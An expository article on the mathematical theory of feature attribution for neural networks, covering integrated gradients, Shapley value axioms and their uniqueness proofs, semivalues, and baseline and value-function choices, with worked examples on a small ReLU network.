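# The mathematical theory of feature attribution for neural networks

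## What is a feature attribution, and what could make one exact?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that gives each feature's share of a machine-learning model's output for one input. For a bank's model that scores loan applications, the features might be age, income and the number of open accounts, and the attribution shows how much each raised or lowered the applicant's score. For a network that labels photographs, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and users usually view the attribution as a heatmap over the picture. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes feature attribution as the predominant approach in explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable.

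Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such a list. SHAP, which is both a method and a software package, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. Integrated gradients adds up derivatives of the model. These and other methods often return different numbers for the same model and input, and nobody has an independent record of the right ones. Theorists therefore often start from properties an attribution should have and work out which methods, if any, have them.

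### Models, baselines and coalitions

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns one number, the output score. Many networks return several numbers, one per class, so the user has to pick one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of the class of interest, which is the class's score before the network turns its scores into probabilities. The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly.

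A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function $\max(0, z)$, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. Its input space falls into regions, the network is an ordinary linear function (plus a constant) inside each region, and the gradient jumps at the borders. One unit with two inputs is enough to show this:

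$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

At the input $(1, 1)$ the output is $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$. How much of that 2 is due to $x_1$, and how much to $x_2$?

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines a feature attribution method as any mapping that takes an input and a model and returns $d$ real numbers, the $j$-th being the attribution of feature $j$. A method that returns zeros for every model satisfies this definition, so further conditions are needed to make an attribution informative.

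Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input $x'$ to compare the input with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline on the grounds that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. Other common choices are the average of the data, a random training example or a blurred copy of the image. The quantity to divide among the features is then $f(x) - f(x')$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the small network outputs $\max(0, -1) = 0$, so the quantity to divide is the full output of 2.

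A coalition is a set of features that one treats as present while treating the others as absent. In the simplest version, present features keep their values from the input and absent ones take their values from the baseline. The rule that assigns an output to every coalition is the value function, written $v$. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, which makes four for the small network:

- $v(\varnothing) = f(0,0) = 0$
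- $v(\{1\}) = f(1,0) = 1$
- $v(\{2\}) = f(0,1) = 0$
- $v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 2$

### Three answers for one small network

Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative at the input by the value of the corresponding feature. At $(1, 1)$ the unit is active and the gradient is $(2, 1)$, so the attribution is $(2 \cdot 1,\; 1 \cdot 1) = (2, 1)$.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each component of the average by the change in that feature. The points on the line are $(\alpha, \alpha)$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The unit is off and the gradient is zero until $3\alpha - 1$ becomes positive, at $\alpha = 1/3$. After that the gradient is $(2, 1)$. The average is therefore two thirds of $(2, 1)$, and since each feature changes by 1, the attribution is $(4/3,\; 2/3)$.

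The Shapley value averages what a feature contributes to the output over all orders in which the features can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, the output goes from 0 to 1 and then to 2, so each feature contributes 1. If $x_2$ is added first, it contributes nothing and $x_1$ then contributes 2. The averages are $(1+2)/2 = 3/2$ for $x_1$ and $(1+0)/2 = 1/2$ for $x_2$.

| Method | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
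|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The attributions in the first row sum to 3, but the output is 2. Near $(1, 1)$ the network equals the linear function $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is $-1$ at the baseline. Gradient times input distributes the difference between 2 and $-1$ across the two inputs, even though the network's output is never below 0.

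Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both divide the correct total, so choosing between them is harder. Integrated gradients follows a straight line, along which the two features always contribute in the ratio of their weights, 2 to 1. The Shapley value gives $x_1$ the unit of output that it produces alone and splits evenly the unit that appears only when both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, discuss a case where the two methods differ more, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients credits everything to $x_1$, which is smaller and so sets the minimum, while the Shapley value gives each feature $1/2$. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", even though one of the methods is their own.

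Attributions depend on the baseline as well as the method. If we change the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1/2, 0)$, where the small network also outputs 0, the unit is active along the whole line to $(1, 1)$, and integrated gradients gives $(2 \cdot 1/2,\; 1 \cdot 1) = (1, 1)$. The Shapley value is also $(1, 1)$, because changing either feature alone raises the output to 1. The two methods now agree and give both features equal attributions, whereas with the baseline $(0, 0)$ both gave $x_1$ the larger one.

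### Why experiments do not pick the winner

We know the small network's formula and can evaluate it at any point, but there are still three answers. More data about the network would not help us choose among them.

A removal test deletes features in the order an attribution ranks them and records the score after each deletion. All three attributions rank $x_1$ first, so they all produce the same sequence, from 2 to 0 and then 0 again, and the test cannot distinguish them. A more demanding test compares each feature's attribution with the drop in score from removing that feature alone. Those drops are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, which exactly match gradient times input, the only one of the three methods whose attributions have the wrong sum. Adding each feature alone to the baseline raises the output by 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, which matches none of the three. Each test assumes a different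 definition of a feature's share, and that definition determines which method does best.

Real networks add further complications. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a test that randomly varies the highest-ranked pixels of an image and measures the fall in the score. But the altered images may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. They also considered measuring how much of the attribution lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But a network may have good reason to use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly. They could not think of a test that would separate the effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

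Most later writers have reached the same view. Researchers usually call agreement between an explanation and what the model computes "faithfulness", and they usually measure it with some version of the removal test. Haufe and colleagues object that several of the methods being tested, including Shapley values, are also based on removal, so the test misses the same problems the methods do. Real datasets contain no true attributions to check against. Synthetic datasets can, if the experimenter decides in advance which features carry information, but they validate a method only for the situations the experimenter constructed. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that different evaluation strategies often lead to very different conclusions about the same methods, and that no strategy is widely accepted as objective.

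### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named and measured this difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They applied six methods to models for four datasets, training some of the models themselves and taking others ready-made. One dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features each and labels them as high or low risk for reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, they ranked the seven features by each method and computed the rank correlation between every two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and $-1$ for reversed ones. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative on multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. For a classifier of news articles, they compared the top 11 words, and in most cases two methods placed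 fewer than a tenth of them at the same rank.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements between methods in their own work. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study, participants either settled the disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

These figures are from 2022 and concern the models of that time, but the pattern is still instructive. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Pairs that crossed between these two groups disagreed strongly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) had already made a distinction that probably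 explains this. Its example is a model of an investor's future capital, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. An investor deciding where to put the next coin needs the gradient, $(1.05, 10)$, which favors the second asset. How much each asset contributes to the total is a different question. If the investor has put 1,000 into the first asset and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 100, which reverses the order. At least part of the measured disagreement is of this kind. Sarpong and Commey go further and hold that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers.

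Later work has tried to identify the causes of this disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) builds on an analysis that traces it to differences in how methods treat interactions and correlations among features. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, adds that a single method can give conflicting attributions when the user changes its settings, most of all the baseline. It also warns that methods can agree closely and all be wrong. This happens in the small network. Occlusion, which credits each feature with the drop in output after its removal, gives $(2, 1)$, the same as gradient times input, and both lists sum to 1 more than the output.

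### Three meanings of "exact"

In the literature, an "exact" attribution can mean any of three things, and an attribution may be exact in one sense but not in another.

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the output minus the reference output. Ancona and colleagues note that it is also called "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency". It is a useful but weak check, because it is a single equation for $d$ unknowns. On the small network, every pair $(a,\, 2-a)$ satisfies it, including $(-5, 7)$.

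Reconstruction exactness is a stronger condition because it requires the explanation to reproduce the network's output for every coalition. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, treats an attribution as a simple model that starts from a reference value and adds the share of each feature present. The paper requires this model to match the network at the explained input, but not elsewhere. On the small network, the Shapley value predicts an output of $3/2$ when only $x_1$ is present and $1/2$ when only $x_2$ is present, whereas the network outputs 1 and 0 respectively.

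No pair of numbers can reproduce the output for every coalition here. To match the single-feature coalitions, the shares would have to be 1 and 0, which don't sum to 2. A third number for the two features together fixes this, giving 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 1 for the pair. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof that such a fix always exists. If every non-empty set of features gets its own number, called its interaction or Harsanyi dividend, then the network's output for any coalition equals the reference output plus the numbers for all the sets contained in that coalition. This lengthens the list from $d$ numbers to $2^d - 1$, which is 127 for the seven features in COMPAS.

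An attribution is computationally exact if the calculation gives the defined value itself rather than an estimate. The small network's Shapley value takes only four evaluations, but the number of coalitions doubles with each new feature, so most software samples some of them and estimates the rest. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that such estimates can be inaccurate for highly non-linear models, and that the true values needed to check them have mostly been unavailable for neural networks.

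An attribution can satisfy completeness and still have an error of this sort. If a program samples only one order of arrival for the small network, it will return $(1, 1)$ or $(2, 0)$, never the correct $(3/2, 1/2)$, yet either result sums to the correct total of 2. Gradient times input can be computed without estimation, since one gradient calculation gives its defined value of $(2, 1)$, but that value sums to 3 and so violates completeness.

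Separately, attributions differ in granularity, the level of detail at which they assign credit. They can assign it to groups of features, single features or interactions among features. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded the change in the score, the main subject stood out only with the larger squares.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

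An attribution of $(3/2, 1/2)$ describes one function at one input, relative to one baseline. It does not show whether $x_1$ is related to what the network is supposed to predict, which is often what users want to know. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast two users. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which parts of the application affected the model's output, so a feature that the model ignores should get no credit, however well it predicts default. A cancer biologist who has trained a model on gene activity wants to find the genes that determine a patient's response to a drug, so a relevant gene deserves credit even if the model relied on a correlated gene instead. In their experiments, a different version of the Shapley value worked better for each purpose.

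Confusing the two aims can lead to bad advice. Haufe and colleagues describe a model that predicts a disease from a symptom the disease causes. An attribution may correctly rank the symptom high, because suppressing it would lower the model's prediction, but doing so would not treat the disease. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effect, arguing that most methods measure causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that users rarely state these assumptions.

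An attribution can achieve one of the two aims without the other, even when no causal question is involved. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictive behaviour can receive substantially different attributions. Attributions agreed closely between models of the same type, but not between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models. Each attribution may be right about its own model, but a claim about which genes or debts matter cannot depend on the type of model the analyst happened to train.

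## Why do Shapley's axioms allow only one formula?

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives every coalition $S$ a number, the amount its members can earn together. The empty coalition earns nothing. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked what each player can expect to gain from taking part in such a game, and proved that exactly one answer meets a short list of requirements. Feature attribution applies this result to a model by treating the features as players and the value function as $v$, after subtracting any non-zero reference output so that the empty coalition gets 0.

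The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With three players, the weight is $1/3$ when $i$ arrives first, $1/6$ for each of the two coalitions containing one other player, and $1/3$ when $i$ arrives last.

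### The four axioms

Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the standard list of axioms:

- Efficiency: the values sum to $v(N)$, the amount all players earn together. For attributions, this is completeness.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
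- Additivity: for two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

Shapley listed three axioms, because he combined efficiency and the null-player property in an axiom about "carriers". A carrier is a set of players such that no player outside it changes what any coalition earns. The axiom requires the members of every carrier to share exactly $v(N)$. Since $N$ is a carrier, efficiency follows. If $i$ is a null player, then $N$ without $i$ is also a carrier, so $i$ gets 0.

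Averaging over orders satisfies all four axioms. Within one order, each player starts from the total that the previous player reached, so the contributions sum to $v(N)$. A null player contributes nothing in any order. Swapping two symmetric players in every order swaps their contributions, so their averages agree. A player's marginal contribution in $v + w$ is the sum of its marginal contributions in $v$ and $w$. It is harder to prove that no other rule satisfies all four axioms.

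### The uniqueness proof

The proof breaks a game into a sum of simple games, for each of which the axioms allow only one answer. Each simple game is a multiple $c\,u_T$ of a unanimity game, where $c$ is any number and $T$ is a non-empty set of players. The unanimity game $u_T$ assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other coalition.

1. A player outside $T$ never changes the payoff, so the null-player axiom gives that player 0.
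2. Any two members of $T$ are symmetric, because a coalition that lacks either of them earns 0. They get equal values.
3. By efficiency the values sum to $c$, so each member of $T$ gets $c/|T|$.

It remains to write an arbitrary game as a sum of such pieces. The coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi:

$$a(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T,\; R \neq \varnothing} a(R).$$

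The dividend of $T$ is what $T$ earns beyond the dividends of its smaller subsets. One starts with single players, for whom $a(\{i\}) = v(\{i\})$, and works upwards, so each dividend has only one possible value. Moving the sum to the other side shows that $v(T)$ is the total of all dividends inside $T$, which means that $v = \sum_T a(T)\,u_T$. Additivity now combines the pieces:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a(T)}{|T|}.$$

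Every rule that satisfies the axioms must return this number. Averaging over orders satisfies them, so the two formulas agree.

The small network's dividends are 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 1 for the pair, so the formula gives $(1 + 1/2,\; 0 + 1/2) = (3/2,\, 1/2)$.

In a linear model, every set of more than one feature has a dividend of zero, so no dividend has to be split between features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) proves that occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients return exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline.

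Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only for games that one can build by adding and subtracting subgames of $v$, where a subgame is the same game with some players permanently inactive. This weakens the objection that the proof explains one network by applying the axioms to artificial unanimity games that nobody trained and nobody wants explained. For the small network, the difference $f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, 0)$ has the unanimity game of the pair as its value function, and both terms come from the network itself.

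Hart describes another derivation, developed with Andreu Mas-Colell, that doesn't require comparing games. It assigns one number $P$, the potential, to the game and to each of its subgames, and pays each player the drop in $P$ when that player leaves. The only requirement is that these payments sum to what the players earn together. For the small network, $P$ is 0 with no features, 1 with $x_1$ alone and 0 with $x_2$ alone. With both features, the requirement is $(P - 0) + (P - 1) = 2$, so $P = 3/2$. The payments are $3/2 - 0 = 3/2$ for $x_1$ and $3/2 - 1 = 1/2$ for $x_2$, which match the Shapley values.

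### SHAP's three properties and Young's theorem

Lundberg and Lee extended the uniqueness result to models using three properties of their own. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the explained input get 0. For example, if the features are the words of a vocabulary, words that do not occur in the sentence get no credit. The null-player axiom instead covers features that are present but have no effect.

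Consistency concerns two models, $f$ and $f'$, at the same input. If a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in $f'$ as in $f$, its attribution must also be at least as large in $f'$. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties.

Consistency excludes some methods used in practice. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) point to the Saabas method for decision trees, which satisfies the other two properties but not consistency. The method follows the input down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature tested at that point. Suppose a tree returns 8 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and that all four combinations are equally common in the data. If the tree tests $x_1$ first, then for the input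 where both features are 1, the average goes from 2 to 4 to 8, and $x_2$ gets 4. A second tree returns 1 more whenever $x_2$ is 1, and tests $x_2$ first. For the same input, its average goes from 2.5 to 5 to 9, and $x_2$ gets only 2.5, although its influence has grown. With the same averages as the value function, the Shapley value of $x_2$ rises from 3 to 3.5.

The idea is older than SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee acknowledge. Young calls the same condition strong monotonicity in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (1982), a working paper that preceded his 1985 article. He proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric value that satisfies it, without assuming additivity or the null-player property. His proof needs only a weaker consequence of monotonicity, that a player's value depends solely on that player's own marginal contributions.

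The null-player property follows. In the game where every coalition earns 0, symmetry and efficiency give every player a value of 0. If a player is null in another game, its marginal contributions there are all 0, as they are in this game, so its value is also 0.

The rest of the proof is an induction on the number of non-zero dividends. In the small network, these belong to $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. Deleting the dividend of $\{1\}$ doesn't change the marginal contributions of $x_2$, so it doesn't change the value of $x_2$ either. This deletion leaves the unanimity game of the pair, where $x_2$ gets $1/2$, so by efficiency $x_1$ gets $3/2$ in the original game. In larger games, the same kind of deletion determines the value of any player who is missing from at least one set with a non-zero dividend. Players who belong to all those sets are symmetric, so they divide the remainder equally.

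Young's theorem shows that efficiency, symmetry and consistency together imply additivity, so anyone who doubts additivity must also doubt at least one of those three conditions.

Lundberg and Lee's three properties, as stated, do not imply symmetry, which they leave out as redundant in their setting. For example, a rule could always add the features in numerical order and credit each with its marginal contribution. For every model, the credits sum to the right total, and absent features can get 0. If all of a feature's marginal contributions grow, so does the one the rule uses. The rule therefore has all three properties, yet it gives $(1, 1)$ on the small network instead of $(3/2,\, 1/2)$. SHAP values are unique only if symmetry is added as a fourth condition.

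### What the axioms mean for a model

Efficiency makes sense when partners divide a profit, because all the money has to be distributed. For a model, it gives meaning to the sum of the attributions, but not to the individual terms. The $3/2$ for $x_1$ is an average, not the effect of any single change to the input. The statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman raise this problem in *Feature Importance* (2023), asking, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" They discuss importance across a whole dataset, where $v(S)$ measures how well one can predict from the features in $S$, but the question applies equally to single predictions. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that irrelevant features can get non-zero importance.

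Uniqueness also depends heavily on efficiency. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines methods that return a best set of features instead of a list of numbers. These methods have close analogues of symmetry, the null-player property and Young's condition, but apparently no analogue of efficiency or additivity. The properties they do have do not single out one method.

Shapley's symmetry axiom compares features by what they do in coalitions rather than by their role in the formula. It requires an equal split for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ because neither feature produces anything alone, which makes the two symmetric in the game even though their values differ. Ancona and colleagues use a weaker version, which requires equal attributions only if swapping the two variables leaves the function unchanged and both variables have the same input value and the same baseline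 value. The input values differ at $(1, 3)$, so the result $(1, 0)$ from integrated gradients does not violate this version.

Equal treatment may also be wrong for the user's purpose. If a person's education affects their income, and a model uses both, a user may want to credit education first and income only with what it adds. Frye, Rowat and Feige make this kind of objection in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), arguing that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models.

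The null-player axiom is the least controversial of the four, since a feature with no connection to the output should get no credit for it. But whether a feature the model ignores counts as null depends on how the value function $v$ represents absent features. If it replaces them with values that are likely given the present features, a feature the model never uses can still change $v$.

Hart notes that the sum in the additivity axiom can be replaced by an average, which has a natural interpretation. If a coin toss decides which of two games the players will play, a player's value before the toss is the average of that player's values in the two games. Similarly, if a bank averages the scores of two networks, it seems reasonable for each feature's attribution to be the average of its attributions in the two. Frye and colleagues note that the same holds for any fixed weighted sum of models.

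Additivity is harder to justify for a single network. The network's final score is often a weighted sum of hidden units, and additivity then requires the score's attribution to be the same weighted sum of the units' attributions. Ancona and colleagues justify this by the need to preserve linear relations inside the network. But a user who sees only the score has no reason to care how the network splits it among its units. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason why importance should be additive, particularly when features interact, or why the axioms should refer to every submodel. Young's theorem answers the objection to additivity only for someone who finds consistency more convincing. It doesn't answer the objection to submodels, because consistency also refers to every coalition.

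An axiom that suits one task may be harmful in another. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen accept the uniqueness theorem in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), but use toy counterexamples to question whether its axioms are suitable for choosing which features to keep. Suppose features A and B are copies of each other, worth 1 whether one or both are present, and feature C adds 0.6 to any coalition. The Shapley values are 0.5 each for A and B, and 0.6 for C. Splitting the credit equally between the copies is fair, but it ranks C first, even though an analyst who can keep only one feature should keep A or B.

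### Dropping an axiom

Each axiom excludes rules that the other three would permit. Without the null-player axiom, a rule could give every feature $v(N)/n$, even one that the network ignores. On the small network, this gives $(1, 1)$. Without additivity, a rule could split each joint dividend in proportion to the size of the output that each member produces alone, or equally if they all produce nothing. On the small network, $x_2$ produces nothing alone, so $x_1$ gets the whole joint unit and the result is $(2, 0)$.

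Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out exactly what becomes possible without efficiency. They kept linearity and symmetry, and required that a player who always adds the same amount gets that amount. They also required that nobody gets a negative value in a game where larger coalitions never earn less. The remaining rules, called semivalues, all have the form

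$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the weights are non-negative, depend only on the size of $S$, and sum to 1 over all coalitions without $i$. With two features, there is one free number, the weight $q$ on joining the empty coalition, and the small network gets $(2 - q,\; 1 - q)$. The Shapley value is the case $q = 1/2$. Setting $q = 0$ gives occlusion's $(2, 1)$, and $q = 1$ gives $(1, 0)$, the effect of adding each feature alone to the baseline.

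The Banzhaf value, which game theorists first used to measure voting power, is the semivalue that weights all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions equally. It equals the Shapley value when there are two features but can differ when there are three or more. For example, with a baseline of zeros, the function $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ outputs 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature changes the output of only one of the four coalitions it can join, so its Banzhaf value is $1/4$ and the three values sum to $3/4$. The Shapley values are $1/3$ each.

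Whether the missing quarter matters depends on how the numbers are used. Dubey and colleagues call efficiency natural for fair division, but they were interested in rules that describe a player's prospects in a given role. Someone who asks how much a feature typically changes the output is asking about prospects in this sense, and may not need the answers to sum to a particular total.

Dropping symmetry allows the random-order values, which average marginal contributions over orders as the Shapley value does, but can make some orders more likely than others. Haimanko (2000) credits this description, for a fixed set of players, to Weber's *Probabilistic values for games* (1988). If $x_1$ comes first with probability $p$, the small network gets $(2 - p,\; p)$, which ranges from $(2, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Symmetry forces $p = 1/2$. Completeness alone would also permit $(-5, 7)$, which no choice of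 $p$ can produce. Frye and colleagues use the freedom to weight orders unequally by admitting only those that respect a known causal structure. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and causes come first, then $p = 1$ and the attribution is $(1, 1)$.

In *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (1999), Khmelnitskaya replaced Young's symmetry axiom with the null-player property and a monotonicity condition. Without assuming additivity, she proved that the values satisfying the new set of axioms are again exactly the random-order values. Her result confirms that a condition like consistency cannot single out the Shapley value without symmetry.

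### The same network, a different game

All these results take the game as given. An analyst explaining a network must choose which output to explain, and the axioms do not help with that choice.

Suppose a bank approves an application if the small network's score is above 0.5, and the applicant asks about the decision instead of the score. The output is now 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Approval follows when $x_1$ is present, with or without $x_2$, and otherwise the bank rejects:

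| Features present | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (3/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) |

The decision has only one non-zero dividend, which equals 1 and belongs to $x_1$. Feature $x_2$ accounts for a quarter of the score but is a null player in the decision. If the bank raises its threshold to 1.5, approval requires both features, and the values become $(1/2,\, 1/2)$. The network, input and baseline are the same throughout, but the games differ, and the axioms allow only one pair of values for each game.

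Milder changes to the output than thresholding have a similar effect. If the score is a logit and the analyst explains the corresponding probability instead, the outputs for the four coalitions are about 0.50, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.88. Feature $x_1$ then gets about 80% of the increase in probability, compared with 75% of the increase in score. Multiplying the score by a constant leaves the percentages unchanged, but a nonlinear transformation generally changes them because it alters the joint dividends relative to the individual ones.

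Lundberg and Lee's theorem assumes a given mapping from present and absent features to model inputs, so its guarantee holds only once someone has chosen that mapping. Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. Two analysts can explain the same output, accept all four axioms and compute without error, yet get different Shapley values because they represent an absent feature differently.

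## What does it mean to remove a feature from a network's input?

The small network cannot compute $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ if $x_2$ is missing. Like nearly every network, it needs a number for each input. To get its output "without" a feature, an analyst has to replace the feature's value with another number, or average the outputs over several replacements. Besides the fixed baseline, researchers use two rules that draw the replacements from data.

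### Three value functions

Let $x_S$ stand for the explained input's values on the present features $S$, let $\bar S$ be the set of absent features, and let $X$ be a random example from the data. The three main value functions are:

- Fixed baseline: $v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$. This is the rule used so far, with baseline $x'$.
- Marginal expectation: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})]$. Absent features take their values from a random example, whatever the present features are, and $v$ is the average output over all such draws.
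- Conditional expectation: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The average covers only examples that agree with the explained input on the present features.

Under the second and third rules, $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average output, so the attributions add up to the difference between the output and that average. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". Others, including *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), instead use "interventional" for a rule that follows the causal relations among the features.

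The marginal and conditional rules give the same result when the features are independent, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose the data contain only the inputs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, equally often. If only $x_1$ is present, the marginal rule sets $x_1 = 1$ and lets $x_2$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the average is $(1+2)/2 = 3/2$. The conditional rule averages only over examples with $x_1 = 1$, which are all $(1,1)$, so the result is 2.

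| Features present | Baseline $(0,0)$ | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | (3/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The conditional values are equal because each feature reveals the other, so the weights of 2 and 1 inside the network no longer matter.

If the network is instead $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the data are the same, the marginal values at $(1,1)$ are $(1/2,\, 0)$. The conditional values are $(1/4,\, 1/4)$, so $x_2$ gets half the credit although $g$ does not depend on it. This example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). Conditioning on $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from $1/2$ to 1, so $x_2$ is not a null player in the conditional game and the result does not violate Shapley's null-player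 axiom.

### Choosing a baseline

A fixed baseline requires no data, but moving it can reverse the ranking of the features. If we move the baseline of the small network from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, the outputs are 1 with no features, 1 with $x_1$, 2 with $x_2$ and 2 with both. The Shapley values change from $(3/2,\, 1/2)$ to $(0,\, 1)$. Feature $x_1$ had three quarters of the credit and now has none, because its value is the same in the input and the baseline, so switching it on changes nothing.

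Integrated gradients also gives $(0,\, 1)$ here. Deng and colleagues show that a family of gradient methods multiplies an averaged gradient by $x_i - b_i$, the difference between a feature's value and its baseline value, so a feature at its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero. With a black picture as the baseline, black pixels get zero attribution, even in a photograph of a black cat.

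Gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero, because it multiplies the gradient by $x_i$, and what zero means depends on the units. If a score rises by 1 for each degree Celsius, a temperature of 20 °C gets an attribution of 20. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 degrees, the slope is $5/9$, and the attribution is about 38. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proposes an axiom to prevent this, affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when the units of the model, the input and the baseline are converted together.

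They see the freedom to choose a baseline as partly an advantage. For example, someone refused a loan has little use for an explanation based on their age. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of zero, and the attribution covers only what the applicant could change. They concede that choosing a baseline takes thought and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

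One can then average the attributions over baselines drawn from the data, which gives exactly the marginal Shapley values. In the example, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives $(3/2,\, 1/2)$ and the baseline $(1,1)$ gives $(0,\, 0)$, so the average is $(3/4,\, 1/4)$. Using the average input $(1/2,\, 1/2)$ as a single baseline instead gives $(1,\, 1/2)$, which has a different sum. An older method draws each feature's baseline value separately. This adds the baselines $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and gives $(7/8,\, 3/8)$.

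### One theorem, many Shapley values

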